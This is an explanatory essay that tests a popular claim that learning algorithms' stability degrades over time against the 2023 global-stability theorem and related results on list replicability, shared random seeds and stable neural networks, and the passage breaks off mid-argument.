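# Does the stability of learning algorithms degrade over time? The evidence and the mathematical limits on prediction

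## What is claimed, and what "stability" can mean

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Spam filters and chatbots are made this way. The examples always predate the software's use, which raises the question of how well the software keeps working as they age. A popular answer is that mathematicians have proved it cannot keep working well. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a feature for the online journal The Quantum Record, Myers wrote that "the stability of algorithms degrades over time" and that no amount of programming can avoid the consequences. He was referring to the proof of a theorem in theoretical computer science in *Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023).

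The feature is undated, but it most likely appeared in the first months of 2024. Myers counts nine years since an event in 2015, and The Quantum Record's *Philosophy of Technology* page lists the piece below another feature, which Myers dates to May 2024 in *Editing Our Human Selves*.

Myers worries that a chatbot's information goes stale because its training data stop at some date, while people go on learning things, holding elections and changing what they mean by their words. He illustrates this with an AI-generated image, for which he requested a robot that congratulates a president on her election, unaware that the result fell the day before. The worry is sensible and needs no theorem, but Myers says the proof establishes that as the time between training and prompt grows, "so does the probability of machine learning error". He reports that the researchers wanted an algorithm to generate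 the same predictor at least 99% of the time and could not raise the figure above 1%. He also calculates that an error rate of 0.01% over a trillion possible word combinations makes 100 million errors, and says that each error produces another, so that one becomes two, then four, eight and sixteen. The multiplication is correct, but the doubling is an assumption, and Chase and colleagues have no result about errors producing more errors.

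Yehudayoff's own university, the University of Copenhagen, had described the result differently. The main point of its 11 January announcement, *New study pinpoints the weaknesses in AI* (2024), is that, apart from simple problems, nobody can create machine-learning algorithms "that will always be stable". The announcement does not mention decline over time. Its example is a road sign with a sticker on it. A human driver ignores the sticker, but a machine may make a mistake because the sign now differs from the ones in its training data. Yehudayoff explained that one would like an algorithm to be stable, meaning that "if the input is changed slightly the output will remain almost the same". He added that his group had not worked directly on automated cars, and that an algorithm that errs only in a few very rare circumstances may well be acceptable. He described the work as a language for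 discussing weaknesses, and said it might later lead to guidelines for testing.

The word "always" may have contributed to the misunderstanding. In everyday English it means at all times, but in a theorem of this sort it means for every possible source of data. Thirteen days after the announcement, SciTechDaily reprinted it under a more alarming title, *AI's Achilles Heel* (2024), still without mentioning ageing. Myers may have started from one of these versions, since he places all three authors at Copenhagen, whereas the paper gives an Oxford address for Chase and one at the Technion in Haifa for Moran. In The Quantum Record's teaser for his feature, the paper's term "global stability" has become "global instability over time".

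### Samples, predictors and the missing calendar

Both accounts depend on the words "input" and "output", which learning theory uses at two different levels. To build a spam filter, somebody collects a few thousand emails and marks each one as spam or not spam. These marked emails are the *training sample*. The *learning rule* is a procedure that takes the whole sample as input and outputs a *predictor*. The predictor is a fixed function that takes any email as input, including one nobody has written yet, and outputs a verdict. The *loss* is a number that measures how bad a verdict is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one.

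Theorists model the source of the emails as a *probability distribution*, a list, which nobody gets to see, of every possible email with its correct label and its probability. They usually assume that the examples are *independent draws from the same distribution*, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). This is like drawing tickets from a drum, putting each one back and shaking the drum before drawing again, so that no ticket influences the next and the contents of the drum never change. A predictor's *risk* is its average loss over the whole distribution, and its *training error* is its average loss over the training sample.

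Time plays no role in this setup, which assumes that all the examples come from one fixed distribution. The mathematics is the same whether they are collected in an afternoon or over a decade. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) also assumes that the learning algorithm ignores the order of its examples. To say anything about next year, a theorist needs a second distribution or one that changes over time.

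Myers's account departs from the paper in several places. He explains "predictor" as another name for the independent variable, which is how statisticians use the word for quantities that go into a forecast, such as age or income. Chase and colleagues use it for the function that training produces. His account also departs from the paper on "inputs". The two i.i.d. inputs in the paper are two entire training samples, not prompts. The paper also describes a partial remedy, in which a learning rule almost always returns one of a short list of predictors. Myers likens this to the three drafts that Google's Gemini chatbot let its users choose between, but those are replies from a model whose training is over. The 1% limit holds for particular families of learning problems given in the paper, not for machine learning in general.

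### Four properties with one name

*Algorithmic stability* goes back to the 1970s and concerns single training examples. Change one example, train again, and see how far the result has moved. Bousquet and Elisseeff set out several versions, of which the strictest is *uniform stability*. Write $S$ for a training sample of $m$ examples, $A_S$ for the predictor that the rule $A$ returns, $S^{\setminus i}$ for the same sample without its $i$-th example, and $\ell$ for the loss. The rule has uniform stability $\beta$ if

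$$|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)| \le \beta$$

for every possible sample $S$, every $i$, and every example $z$ on which one might test the predictor. The number $\beta$ is thus a ceiling on the worst case. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so a replacement moves the loss by at most $2\beta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff keep the word "stable" for rules whose $\beta$ falls in proportion to $1/m$: with ten times as many examples, the ceiling on the influence of each one is a tenth as high.

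The reason for wanting this is *generalization*, the question whether a predictor that did well on its training sample will also do well on fresh examples. A rule that leans heavily on individual examples comes close to memorising them, and the training error then flatters it. Bousquet and Elisseeff turned this into a guarantee. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

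$$R \le R_{\mathrm{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $R$ is the risk and $R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ the training error. If $\beta = c/m$ for some constant $c$, then $4m\beta$ is simply $4c$, and the terms added to the training error shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{m}$. As Zhang, in *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, a set of lecture notes, points out, a bound of this kind needs a $\beta$ that falls faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$. The guarantee covers emails that nobody has seen, so long as they come out of the same drum. It covers next year's emails only if nothing relevant about email has changed.

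Not every learning rule is stable, and whether a given rule is can depend on the version of stability used. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar old ones, is stable when stability is measured by the average effect of removing an example. Bousquet and Elisseeff found that it has only a trivial guarantee of uniform stability when the loss is the absolute error of the vote. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, add that many complex modern algorithms are unstable in experiments or too complicated for anyone to prove stable.

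Testing is a poor substitute for a proof of stability. Luo and Barber studied testers who can run an algorithm but cannot look inside it, and who want a test that is valid for any algorithm and any source of data. Suppose a tester calls an algorithm unstable if leaving out one training example shifts a prediction noticeably more than 10% of the time, accepts a 5% risk of passing an unstable algorithm, and has the equivalent of ten full training runs to work with. Luo and Barber's formula implies that even a perfectly stable algorithm would then pass at most about 14% of the time. For a large language model, ten full training runs would be extremely expensive. There are therefore mathematical limits on what anyone can learn about an algorithm's stability from such tests, and these limits too do not depend on the date.

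The 2023 theorem is about *global stability*, which concerns whether a learning rule returns the same predictor when it is trained again on an entirely new sample from the same distribution. Bun, Livni and Moran introduced the idea in 2020 for work on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a result reveals little about any one person's data. Chase and colleagues call a rule $\rho$-globally stable if, for every distribution, there is a single predictor that the rule returns with probability at least $\rho$. Two spam filters that disagree about even one conceivable email count as different predictors, however similar they are in use. Chase and colleagues list a softer version, in which the two predictors need only be close to each other, among the questions for future work.

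The road sign illustrates *input robustness*, which is how little a trained predictor's output changes when its input is slightly altered, so it belongs under neither heading. The sticker and the theorem both involve a change that should not matter, but the sticker alters a picture, while the theorem is about altering the training sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff made a similar distinction in 2002 between the randomness of sampling and noise in the measurements, and chose to study mainly the sampling.

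Several of Myers's examples are also about robustness. In one, a Briton asks about the effect of "lifts" on architecture, a Canadian asks about "elevators", and both should get the same answer. In another, from 2015, Google's software labelled a photo of two Black people as gorillas, although it identified Black people correctly in other photos. That was a grave failure of a product in use, but his account of it does not depend on the model's age, just as a sticker can cause a new car to make an error.

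Most people would take the claim to be about *temporal reliability*, which is whether an unchanged predictor stays accurate when tested on data from later and later dates. One would also check its *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities it gives and the frequencies that follow. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. A *frozen model*, one whose parameters no longer change, is a fixed function, so it will classify the same email the same way in ten years as it does today. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but a frozen one keeps drawing from the same probabilities for a given prompt. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from a change in the data, which specialists call drift.

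| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | Does time appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic stability | One example in the training sample | The other examples and the learning rule | No |
| Global stability | The whole training sample | The learning rule and the distribution behind the sample | No |
| Input robustness | Small details of an input to a trained model | The trained model | No |
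| Temporal reliability | The date of the test data | The trained model | Yes |

Stability can also mean that a model's structure stays much the same each time its owners retrain it on a new batch of data, as in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024). This sense does involve time, but engineers can choose this kind of stability, though it may reduce the model's predictive power.

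### An average, this year and next

A learning rule that only averages its data becomes more stable as it gets more data. If it receives $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the share of a shop's customers who paid by card on each of $n$ days, its forecast for any other day is their mean. Replacing one number changes the sum by at most 1, so it changes the mean by at most $1/n$. One wrong entry can therefore move the forecast by up to 0.1 with 10 days of data, and by up to 0.001 with 1,000 days. If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, it changes by no more than the forecast does. Zhang works through a similar example with squared error and a penalty that pulls the mean towards zero. The bound there is $6B^2/((1+\lambda)n)$, where $B$ limits the size of the data and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, so it also falls in proportion to $1/n$.

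Suppose the true average was 0.40 in the year of the records and is 0.70 a year later. The forecast is still about 0.40, which is 0.30 too low. If a chain of shops had a million such records, no single record could shift its forecast by more than a millionth, but the forecast would be just as wrong. The $1/n$ in the calculation measures how much one old record matters, not whether the old records resemble the new ones.

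Averaging over more records also raises algorithmic stability while lowering global stability. Suppose each record is one customer, coded 1 for card and 0 for cash, and exactly half of all customers pay by card. In samples of ten customers, the mean is exactly 0.5 about 25% of the time. In samples of 1,000, it is exactly 0.5 only about 2.5% of the time, though that is still the most likely value. The larger sample makes the forecast a hundred times less sensitive to any one customer but about ten times less likely to equal its most probable value. Low global stability is compatible with high accuracy here, since 0.499 and 0.503 are both excellent forecasts.

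A highly stable rule can also be useless. A rule that ignores its data and always answers 0.5 gives the same result every time it is retrained, so Chase and colleagues also require accuracy in the version of global stability they study. In the shop's case, rounding the mean to one decimal place would make the forecast repeat almost every time, with little loss of accuracy. The theorem Chase and colleagues prove establishes whether every learning problem allows a repair of this kind.

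### Three things the claim could mean

"The stability of algorithms degrades over time" can mean that mathematics alone guarantees that a model gets worse as it gets older. Supporting this claim would require a proof in which time, or something that changes with time, is a variable.

The claim can also mean that models that are no longer updated commonly get worse as the world changes. This has to be tested by measurement, and the answer may well differ between a hospital's risk score and a program that recognises animals in photographs.

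The claim can also mean that the systems themselves get worse. A frozen model cannot change, but the provider of a *hosted model*, which it runs and people use over the internet, can alter the model without changing its name. Testing this version of the claim would require asking the same service the same questions on different dates.

Myers draws on all of these at once. We can test his remark that "degradation is already being observed" by measuring old or altered models. His conclusion that no amount of programming can help is much stronger. Only a theorem could support it, because even a long record of decline would not rule out a remedy.

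## The 2023 theorem cited as the proof

Rounding the shop's forecast to one decimal place makes it repeat reliably when the true share of customers paying by card is 0.5, but not when it is 0.45. The mean of a large sample then falls just below 0.45 about as often as just above it, so one batch of records can give a forecast of 0.4 and the next 0.5, however many records each contains. Moving the rounding boundaries creates the same problem at a different share. No other method removes the problem either. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that no method can estimate the bias of even one coin and return a single fixed, accurate answer nearly every time.

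Chase and colleagues studied the same problem for predictors that sort things into two classes. They showed that it isn't always possible to turn a learning rule that returns a particular predictor 1% of the time into one that does so 99% of the time.

### Repeatable and accurate at once

A *hypothesis class*, written $\mathcal{H}$, is a set of candidate predictors, such as all rules that predict minus below some cutoff and plus at or above it. A distribution is *realizable* if predictors in the class can get their error on it down to zero. The labels then contain no noise, and the learning rule only has to identify which candidate is right and how often each kind of input occurs.

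A learning rule $A$ is globally stable for the class, with stability $\rho$ and accuracy $\varepsilon$, if some sample size $n$ has the following property. For every realizable distribution $\mathcal{D}$ there is one predictor $h_{\mathcal{D}}$ whose risk is below $\varepsilon$ and for which

$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}^n}[A(S) = h_{\mathcal{D}}] \ge \rho.$$

Here $S \sim \mathcal{D}^n$ is a sample of $n$ independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$. The global stability of the class, $\rho(\mathcal{H})$, is the highest $\rho$ (strictly, the supremum) that learning rules can reach at every level of accuracy.

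*List replicability* replaces the single predictor with a short list. A rule is list replicable with list size $L$ if, for every realizable distribution, there are $L$ predictors, each with risk at most $\varepsilon$, such that the rule's output is on the list with probability at least $1-\delta$. A large enough sample makes $\delta$ as small as one likes. The list may depend on the distribution but not on the sample. The *list replicability number* $LR(\mathcal{H})$ is the smallest $L$ that suffices for every $\varepsilon$.

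Chase and colleagues proved that

$$\rho(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{LR(\mathcal{H})}, \qquad LR(\mathcal{H}) \ge VC(\mathcal{H}), \qquad LR(\{\pm\}^d) = d.$$

$VC(\mathcal{H})$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and $\{\pm\}^d$ is the class of all $2^d$ ways to label $d$ points. With 100 points, the best attainable global stability is exactly 1%, and with more points it is lower. This gives the main theorem, that for every $\rho_0 > 0$ there is a class whose best attainable global stability is positive but below $\rho_0$.

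One direction of the equation $\rho = 1/LR$ is easy to prove, because if the output nearly always comes from a list of three, some member must turn up about a third of the time. For the other direction, suppose that a rule returns some accurate predictor at least 31% of the time. A new rule can divide a large sample into many batches, run the original rule on each batch, and keep the predictors that turn up in at least 28% of the batches and also do well on examples set aside for testing. With enough batches, every predictor it keeps has a true probability above 25% of being returned by the original rule, and at most three predictors can meet that condition. The new rule therefore draws its output from a list of three, so the class has a global stability of at least one third.

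It follows that $\rho(\mathcal{H})$ can only be 0 or one of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so any class above 50% must be at 100%. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) credits Bun, Livni and Moran with showing in 2020 that no nontrivial class gets above one half. A single point is a trivial case, since every sample reveals its label, so the limit first applies with two points.

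### Two points and an even split

Let $x_0$ be ordinary email and $x_1$ one unusual newsletter, with the label plus for "not spam" and minus for "spam". Ordinary email is always plus. The newsletter makes up a share $q$ of all email. Its label is either always plus or always minus, but which one is not built into the learning rule.

The possible distributions form a line. At the left end, every email is the newsletter, and it is spam. The newsletter gets rarer toward the middle, where it never appears. Past the middle, it returns as legitimate mail and becomes more common, until at the right end every email is the newsletter and it is not spam.

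At each position on the line, the rule has some probability of returning a predictor that labels the newsletter plus. If the rule is accurate, this probability must be near 0 at the left end and near 1 at the right end. It changes without jumps, because the chance of drawing any particular sample changes gradually along the line, so somewhere it must equal one half. At that distribution, half of all trainings end with the newsletter marked as spam and half with it marked as legitimate, so the rule cannot return any single predictor with probability above 50%.

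Suppose a rule trains on 100 emails, copies the labels it sees, and guesses plus for the newsletter if the sample does not contain it. When the newsletter is spam, the rule gets it wrong only if all 100 emails are ordinary, which has probability $(1-q)^{100}$. This equals one half when $q$ is about 0.69%. The rule is then equally likely to return a predictor that makes no mistakes or one that errs on 0.69% of email. It is as unstable as it can be by the theorem's standard, yet every filter it returns is at least 99.3% accurate on this distribution.

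A different rule can move the even split but not remove it. If the rule marks the newsletter as spam only when it appears at least five times in 100 emails, the split moves to a $q$ of a little under 5%, and the worse predictor becomes correspondingly worse.

More data helps with any one of these distributions. If $q$ stays at 0.69% and the original rule gets 1,000 emails instead of 100, it misses the newsletter in only one training run out of 1,024 and returns the same predictor 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 emails, the rule splits evenly between seeing and missing the newsletter when the newsletter's share is about 0.069%. For this rule, each sample size has its own bad distribution, and the share of email affected shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem holds because global stability requires one sample size to work for every distribution.

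### From two points to a hundred

For more points, Chase and colleagues use a higher-dimensional version of the same argument. The point $x_0$ is again always labeled plus. Each of the other $k = d-1$ points, $x_j$, has a parameter $t_j$ that ranges from $-1$ to $1$. The sign of $t_j$ sets the label of $x_j$, and $x_j$ has probability $|t_j|/k$. The remaining probability goes to $x_0$. The possible parameter values form a $k$-dimensional cube, and every point of the cube corresponds to a realizable distribution.

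Next, sort all predictors into $d$ bins. Bin 0 holds those that label every one of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ plus, and bin $j$ holds those whose first minus is at $x_j$. Define

$$g_j(t) = \Pr[\text{output in bin } 0] - \Pr[\text{output in bin } j].$$

When dial $j$ is at $-1$, the point $x_j$ is labeled minus and has probability $1/k$. Every predictor in bin 0 gets it wrong, so an accurate rule almost never returns one, and $g_j$ is at most zero, up to a tiny error term. When the dial is at $+1$, every predictor in bin $j$ gets $x_j$ wrong, so $g_j$ is at least zero, again up to a tiny error term.

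The *Poincaré–Miranda theorem*, which Poincaré conjectured in 1883 and Miranda proved in 1940, covers this situation. If each of $k$ continuous functions on a $k$-dimensional cube is at most zero on one face and at least zero on the opposite face, with a different pair of faces for each function, then all of them are zero at some point. With one dial, this is the intermediate value theorem. With two dials, the cube is a square. The zeros of $g_1$ form a barrier between the left and right edges, and the zeros of $g_2$ form a barrier between the bottom and top edges, so the barriers must cross at a point where both functions are zero.

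At the common zero, all $d$ bins have the same probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so each is $1/d$, and no predictor can be more probable than the bin that contains it. With 100 points there are 99 dials, and at some setting of them no predictor has a probability above 1%.

A simple learning rule attains this limit. It counts how often each point appears, draws a small cutoff at random, copies the observed labels of the points whose frequency is above the cutoff, and labels all the others plus. If the points are ranked from most to least common, the output is the correct labels for the top $j$ points and plus for the rest, with $j$ between 1 and $d$, apart from rare mix-ups between points of nearly equal frequency. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 points, and this rule nearly always picks one of the same 100. It stays accurate because the points below the cutoff are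 too rare to add much error.

The argument with the dials needs a rule whose error is below about $1/d$, which is about 1% for 100 points. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that any rule with an error below one half needs a list of at least $1 + d/2$ predictors, or 51 for the 100 points. This rules out most of the repeatability that a rule might gain by being less accurate. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) raised the bound to the full $d$. With 100 points, even a rule with an error just below one half therefore returns its most frequent predictor at most 1% of the time on the worst distribution.

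These later proofs use a picture that Chase and colleagues also describe, in which each distribution is coloured according to the predictor that the rule returns most often on it. If the rule is accurate, each coloured region is small, because no predictor is accurate on distributions that contradict one another. Small regions that cover a space have to meet, like floor tiles at their corners, and near a corner the rule divides its output between the predictors whose regions touch there. *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (2026) makes this relationship exact by showing that the list size equals the smallest overlap that any suitable cover of the space of distributions can have.

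### The popular reading, line by line

The 1% figure comes from the paper's introduction, where Chase and colleagues describe an algorithm that outputs "the same predictor 1% of the time". This is a frequency over repeated trainings, which could all take place on the same afternoon. If somebody trained 10,000 copies of a rule, each on a fresh sample from the worst distribution for 100 points, the most common predictor would turn up about 100 times.

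Nothing in the theorem corresponds to Myers's interval between training and prompt, since both training samples come from the same unchanging distribution. The only quantity in the definition that could grow is the sample size $n$. Chase and colleagues note that if a class has a globally stable learning rule for one sample size, it has an equally stable one for every larger sample size. Even if we treated $n$ as time because data accumulate, the best attainable stability could never fall.

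The limit of one half puts 99% out of reach in every nontrivial case, so the popular version is too mild in this respect. But the ceiling depends on the class and can be far above 1%. For cutoffs on a scale with finitely many steps, Chase and colleagues found a rule with a list of two, which gives 50%. The rule picks the lowest cutoff whose training error is within a small tolerance. This tolerance rises slightly from each cutoff to the next, so the rule only ever chooses between two neighbouring cutoffs. The number of predictors is a poor guide to the ceiling. A million cutoffs still allow 50%, but Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues showed that a class of $m$ predictors can need a list of $1 + m/2$, so 198 suitably chosen predictors can lower the ceiling to 1%.

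A class has positive global stability exactly when its *Littlestone dimension* is finite. This dimension is defined by a game in which inputs arrive one at a time and the learner guesses each label before seeing the answer. An opponent chooses the inputs and the answers, but some predictor in the class must fit all the answers given so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force. With $2^{20}$ cutoffs, or about a million, the opponent can force 20 mistakes by asking about the middle of the remaining range and contradicting each guess, which halves the range until one cutoff is left. On a continuous scale the halving never ends, so the dimension is infinite. Cutoffs on a continuous scale therefore have a global stability of zero, although they are among the easiest things to learn accurately.

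The theorem is also about the worst distribution, which depends on the learning rule and its sample size. There is no reason to expect real data to follow that distribution, though nobody can inspect the real distribution to make sure. Bad distributions don't have to look contrived. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) studies *parities*, which are predictors that check whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The textbook method is to solve a system of linear equations, and its answer depends on which directions in space the sample covers. If one of these directions appears on average in only one of every $m$ examples, a sample of $m$ examples misses it about 37% of the time, much as the 100 emails missed the newsletter. The paper also gives a single distribution that is bad over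 a huge range of sample sizes. For strings of 400 bits, two samples will almost never cover the same directions, even with half a million examples in each.

Finally, the instability does not reduce accuracy. Every predictor on the list has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. When the labels contain no noise, two such predictors can disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. If each misclassifies 1% of email, they agree on at least 98% of it, so most users could not tell them apart.

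The difference could matter if the data changed later. Suppose the spam newsletter makes up 0.69% of email during training and 30% a year later. Half of the filters trained on 100 emails would still make no mistakes, and the other half would misclassify 30% of the mail. Low global stability can mean that models which look equally good today will perform differently after a change. But the harm in this example comes from the jump to 30%, which is an added assumption, not part of the theorem.

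### Noisy labels and wide margins

Real labels are often noisy, and real hypothesis classes seldom contain a perfect predictor. In this setting, which learning theorists call *agnostic*, a rule only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor in the class. Chase and colleagues left open whether global stability is still possible there. A few months later, Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues showed that a class has positive global stability in the agnostic setting if and only if it is finite. The finite case is trivial because the list can include every predictor in the class.

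Every class of predictors that fits into a computer's memory is finite, but there are already about $10^{301}$ predictors that take up only 1,000 bits, and a guarantee that the output is one of them is useless. For practical purposes, the agnostic result is therefore more discouraging than the theorem that Myers cites. When labels are noisy, equally accurate predictors also may not nearly agree. If the labels are coin tosses, "always plus" and "always minus" are equally good but disagree on every input.

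Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues suggested two ways to relax the requirement, and Blondal, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners*, worked out what each achieves. The first lets the list grow as the demand for accuracy gets stricter. It works for exactly the classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, so it restores everything that was possible without noise. The second considers only distributions on which the class contains a fairly good predictor, and it does not help. Any distribution, however noisy, can be diluted heavily with one easy example whose label is known, which makes the best error in the class small. A rule that was stable on all such low-error distributions could therefore be used to handle any distribution, which Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues had shown to be impossible for infinite classes.

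Even problems that are easy in other respects can have very low global stability. *Large-margin halfspaces* are classifiers that separate inputs with a flat boundary, assuming that no input lies within a distance $\gamma$, called the margin, of that boundary. Support vector machines, a standard tool for sorting text and images, rely on this kind of gap. The Littlestone dimension is at most $1/\gamma^2$, so with a margin of 0.1 an opponent can force at most 100 mistakes, however many dimensions the inputs have. But Blondal and colleagues proved in 2025 that the list size is between $d/2 + 1$ and $d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The sphere-covering paper of 2026 proved that it is exactly $d$ for every margin below about 0.71, so with 1,000 dimensions the global stability is 0.1%.

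This surprised specialists. For ordinary classes, in which every predictor labels every input, several properties had proved equivalent: finite Littlestone dimension, global stability, learnability under differential privacy, and replicability with shared randomness. The equivalence fails when the margin leaves some inputs without a label. Some rules learn large-margin halfspaces privately, or replicably with shared randomness, from a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension.

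### Lists, shared seeds and near agreement

Restricting an algorithm's output to a short list requires more data, and Chen and colleagues calculated how much more for coins. Estimating the biases of $d$ coins to within $\varepsilon$ ordinarily takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ tosses in total. If the answer must nearly always come from a fixed list of $d+1$ accurate answers, the shortest list possible, it takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 coins and a precision of 0.01, that is roughly a hundred million tosses instead of a million. Longer lists require fewer tosses, and a list of $2^d$ answers requires no extra ones. Chase and colleagues point out that publishing a short list also lets others check the claim by repeating the training and seeing whether their result is on the list.

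A *shared random seed* removes the limit of one half. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so two runs with the same seed make the same random choices. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) called a rule reproducible if two runs with the same seed on independent samples return exactly the same output with high probability. They later changed the term to "replicable".

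In the newsletter example, suppose the rule draws a cutoff at random between 0 and 10% and marks the newsletter as spam only if its share of the sample is above the cutoff. If its true share is 5% and two teams each collect 10,000 emails, the shares they observe will differ by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. If both teams use the same cutoff, they reach different verdicts only when it falls between their two figures, which has a probability of about 2.5%. If each team draws its own cutoff, they agree only half of the time. The drawback of the shared cutoff is that the filter may ignore a spam newsletter with a share of up to 10%, and lowering that limit would require more data.

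Impagliazzo and colleagues showed how to bring the agreement as close to 100% as one likes. Chase and colleagues conclude from this that a class whose global stability is below 1% can still be learned so that two runs return the same predictor 99% of the time, provided that the rule is randomised and the runs share a seed. Programming can therefore help, since recording a seed is an everyday programming task. Chase and colleagues note that sharing a seed is not always possible, for example when algorithms run in distant places or nobody recorded the randomness.

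Shared seeds also need more data than ordinary learning. For a class of $M$ predictors without noise, an ordinary rule needs a number of examples proportional to $\log M$. Larsen, Mathiasen, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, built a problem for which a replicable rule needs close to $(\log M)^{3/2}$. Guangjian Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, then settled the worst case. If $\eta$ is the chance that two runs disagree, the number of examples is of the order of

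$$\frac{(\log M)^2}{\varepsilon \eta^2},$$

plus a term for the risk that training fails outright. Making disagreements ten times rarer thus takes a hundred times as much data. A rule that knows in advance how often each input occurs can do better, and then the exponent of $\log M$ is 3/2 and the cost grows only in proportion to $1/\eta$. Computing time is a separate obstacle. For parities over arbitrary distributions, nobody had a replicable rule that was also fast until Noivirt and colleagues found one in 2026. It replaces the textbook method's fragile set of directions with one that it selects by means of a shared random threshold.

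For some classes, even a shared seed is not enough; cutoffs on a continuous scale are again the standard example. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, therefore proposed three weaker requirements, which learning rules can meet even with noisy data. *Pointwise replicability* means that for any single input chosen in advance, two runs will probably give the same label. *Approximate replicability*, the softer version that Chase and colleagues had left for future work, means that the two predictors will probably agree on most inputs. *Semi-replicability* still requires identical predictors but lets the runs share some unlabelled examples as well as the seed.

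The table gives the order of magnitude of the data needed to learn a class of VC dimension $d$ with an error within $\alpha$ of the best possible, holding the permitted chance of disagreement fixed. The last column gives the value for $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| What two runs must agree on | Labelled examples needed | For $d = 100$, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
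|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary learning) | $d/\alpha^2$ | 10,000 |
| The label of any one input | $d/\alpha^2 + 1/\alpha^4$ | 20,000 |
| The labels of most inputs | $d/\alpha^2 + 1/\alpha^4$ | 20,000 |
| Everything, with shared unlabelled examples | $d^2/\alpha^2$ | 1,000,000, plus 1,000 unlabelled |
| Everything, with only a shared seed | Impossible for some classes | – |

A voting method meets the two less demanding requirements. The program trains an ordinary learning rule many times on separate batches and records, for each input, what fraction of the resulting predictors output plus. It then compares this fraction with a random threshold shared by both runs of the program. The two runs will have nearly the same fractions, so the threshold seldom falls between them. The program handles very common inputs separately, because one unlucky threshold for such an input would spoil the accuracy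 of the whole predictor. Halving the chance of disagreement takes about four times as many batches.

The shared seed is still necessary under all three weaker requirements. Hopkins and colleagues used the Poincaré–Miranda theorem again to show that, for any class with a VC dimension of at least two, no accurate deterministic rule can reliably agree with itself on even half of the inputs across all distributions.

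## Other impossibility proofs cited against learned predictors

A recorded seed gets around much of the 2023 limit, so Myers's conclusion that no amount of programming can help needs other support. The closest result concerns *neural networks*, which are predictors that pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that for some problems a good network exists but no program can find it. "Stable" in their title means what the table above calls input robustness.

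### Networks that exist but that no program can find

The problems come from image reconstruction. An MRI scanner records measurements, from which a computer works out the picture, and fewer measurements make for a shorter scan. Write $x$ for the picture as a list of $N$ numbers, $y$ for the $m$ measurements, $A$ for the matrix that describes the scanner, and $e$ for noise. Then $y = Ax + e$, with $m$ smaller than $N$, so infinitely many pictures fit the same measurements. A standard way to choose among them is to minimise

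$$\lambda \|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2.$$

The first term adds up the absolute values of the entries of $x$, which favours *sparse* solutions, those with few nonzero entries. The second measures the misfit. Colbrook and colleagues asked whether a program could train a network to output the minimiser of this formula or of two closely related ones.

It is easy to prove that, for any finite list of measurements, some network returns a correct minimiser for every item on the list. Finding that network is difficult because a computer only ever has the entries of $A$ and $y$ to finitely many digits. Colbrook and colleagues let the program request these entries with an error below $2^{-n}$ for any $n$. They also give it solved examples to train on, but the solutions are for the rounded problem rather than the exact one.

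A problem with two unknowns shows why rounding matters. Suppose $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$, where both coefficients are very close to 1, and we want the solution with the smallest $|x_1| + |x_2|$. This solution uses only the larger coefficient, so it is roughly $(1, 0)$ if $a_1$ is larger and roughly $(0, 1)$ if $a_2$ is. Suppose a program reads both coefficients as 1.000000, then reads more digits, which also agree. It must eventually stop and give an answer, but the unread digits could still make either coefficient the larger one. The two candidate solutions are about 1.41 apart, so any answer is off by about 0.7 or more in one of the two cases. A program that guesses at random will still be that far off at least half the time in one of the cases.

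A network that always outputs $(1, 0)$ and one that always outputs $(0, 1)$ are both trivial to build. One of them is right, but the program cannot determine which.

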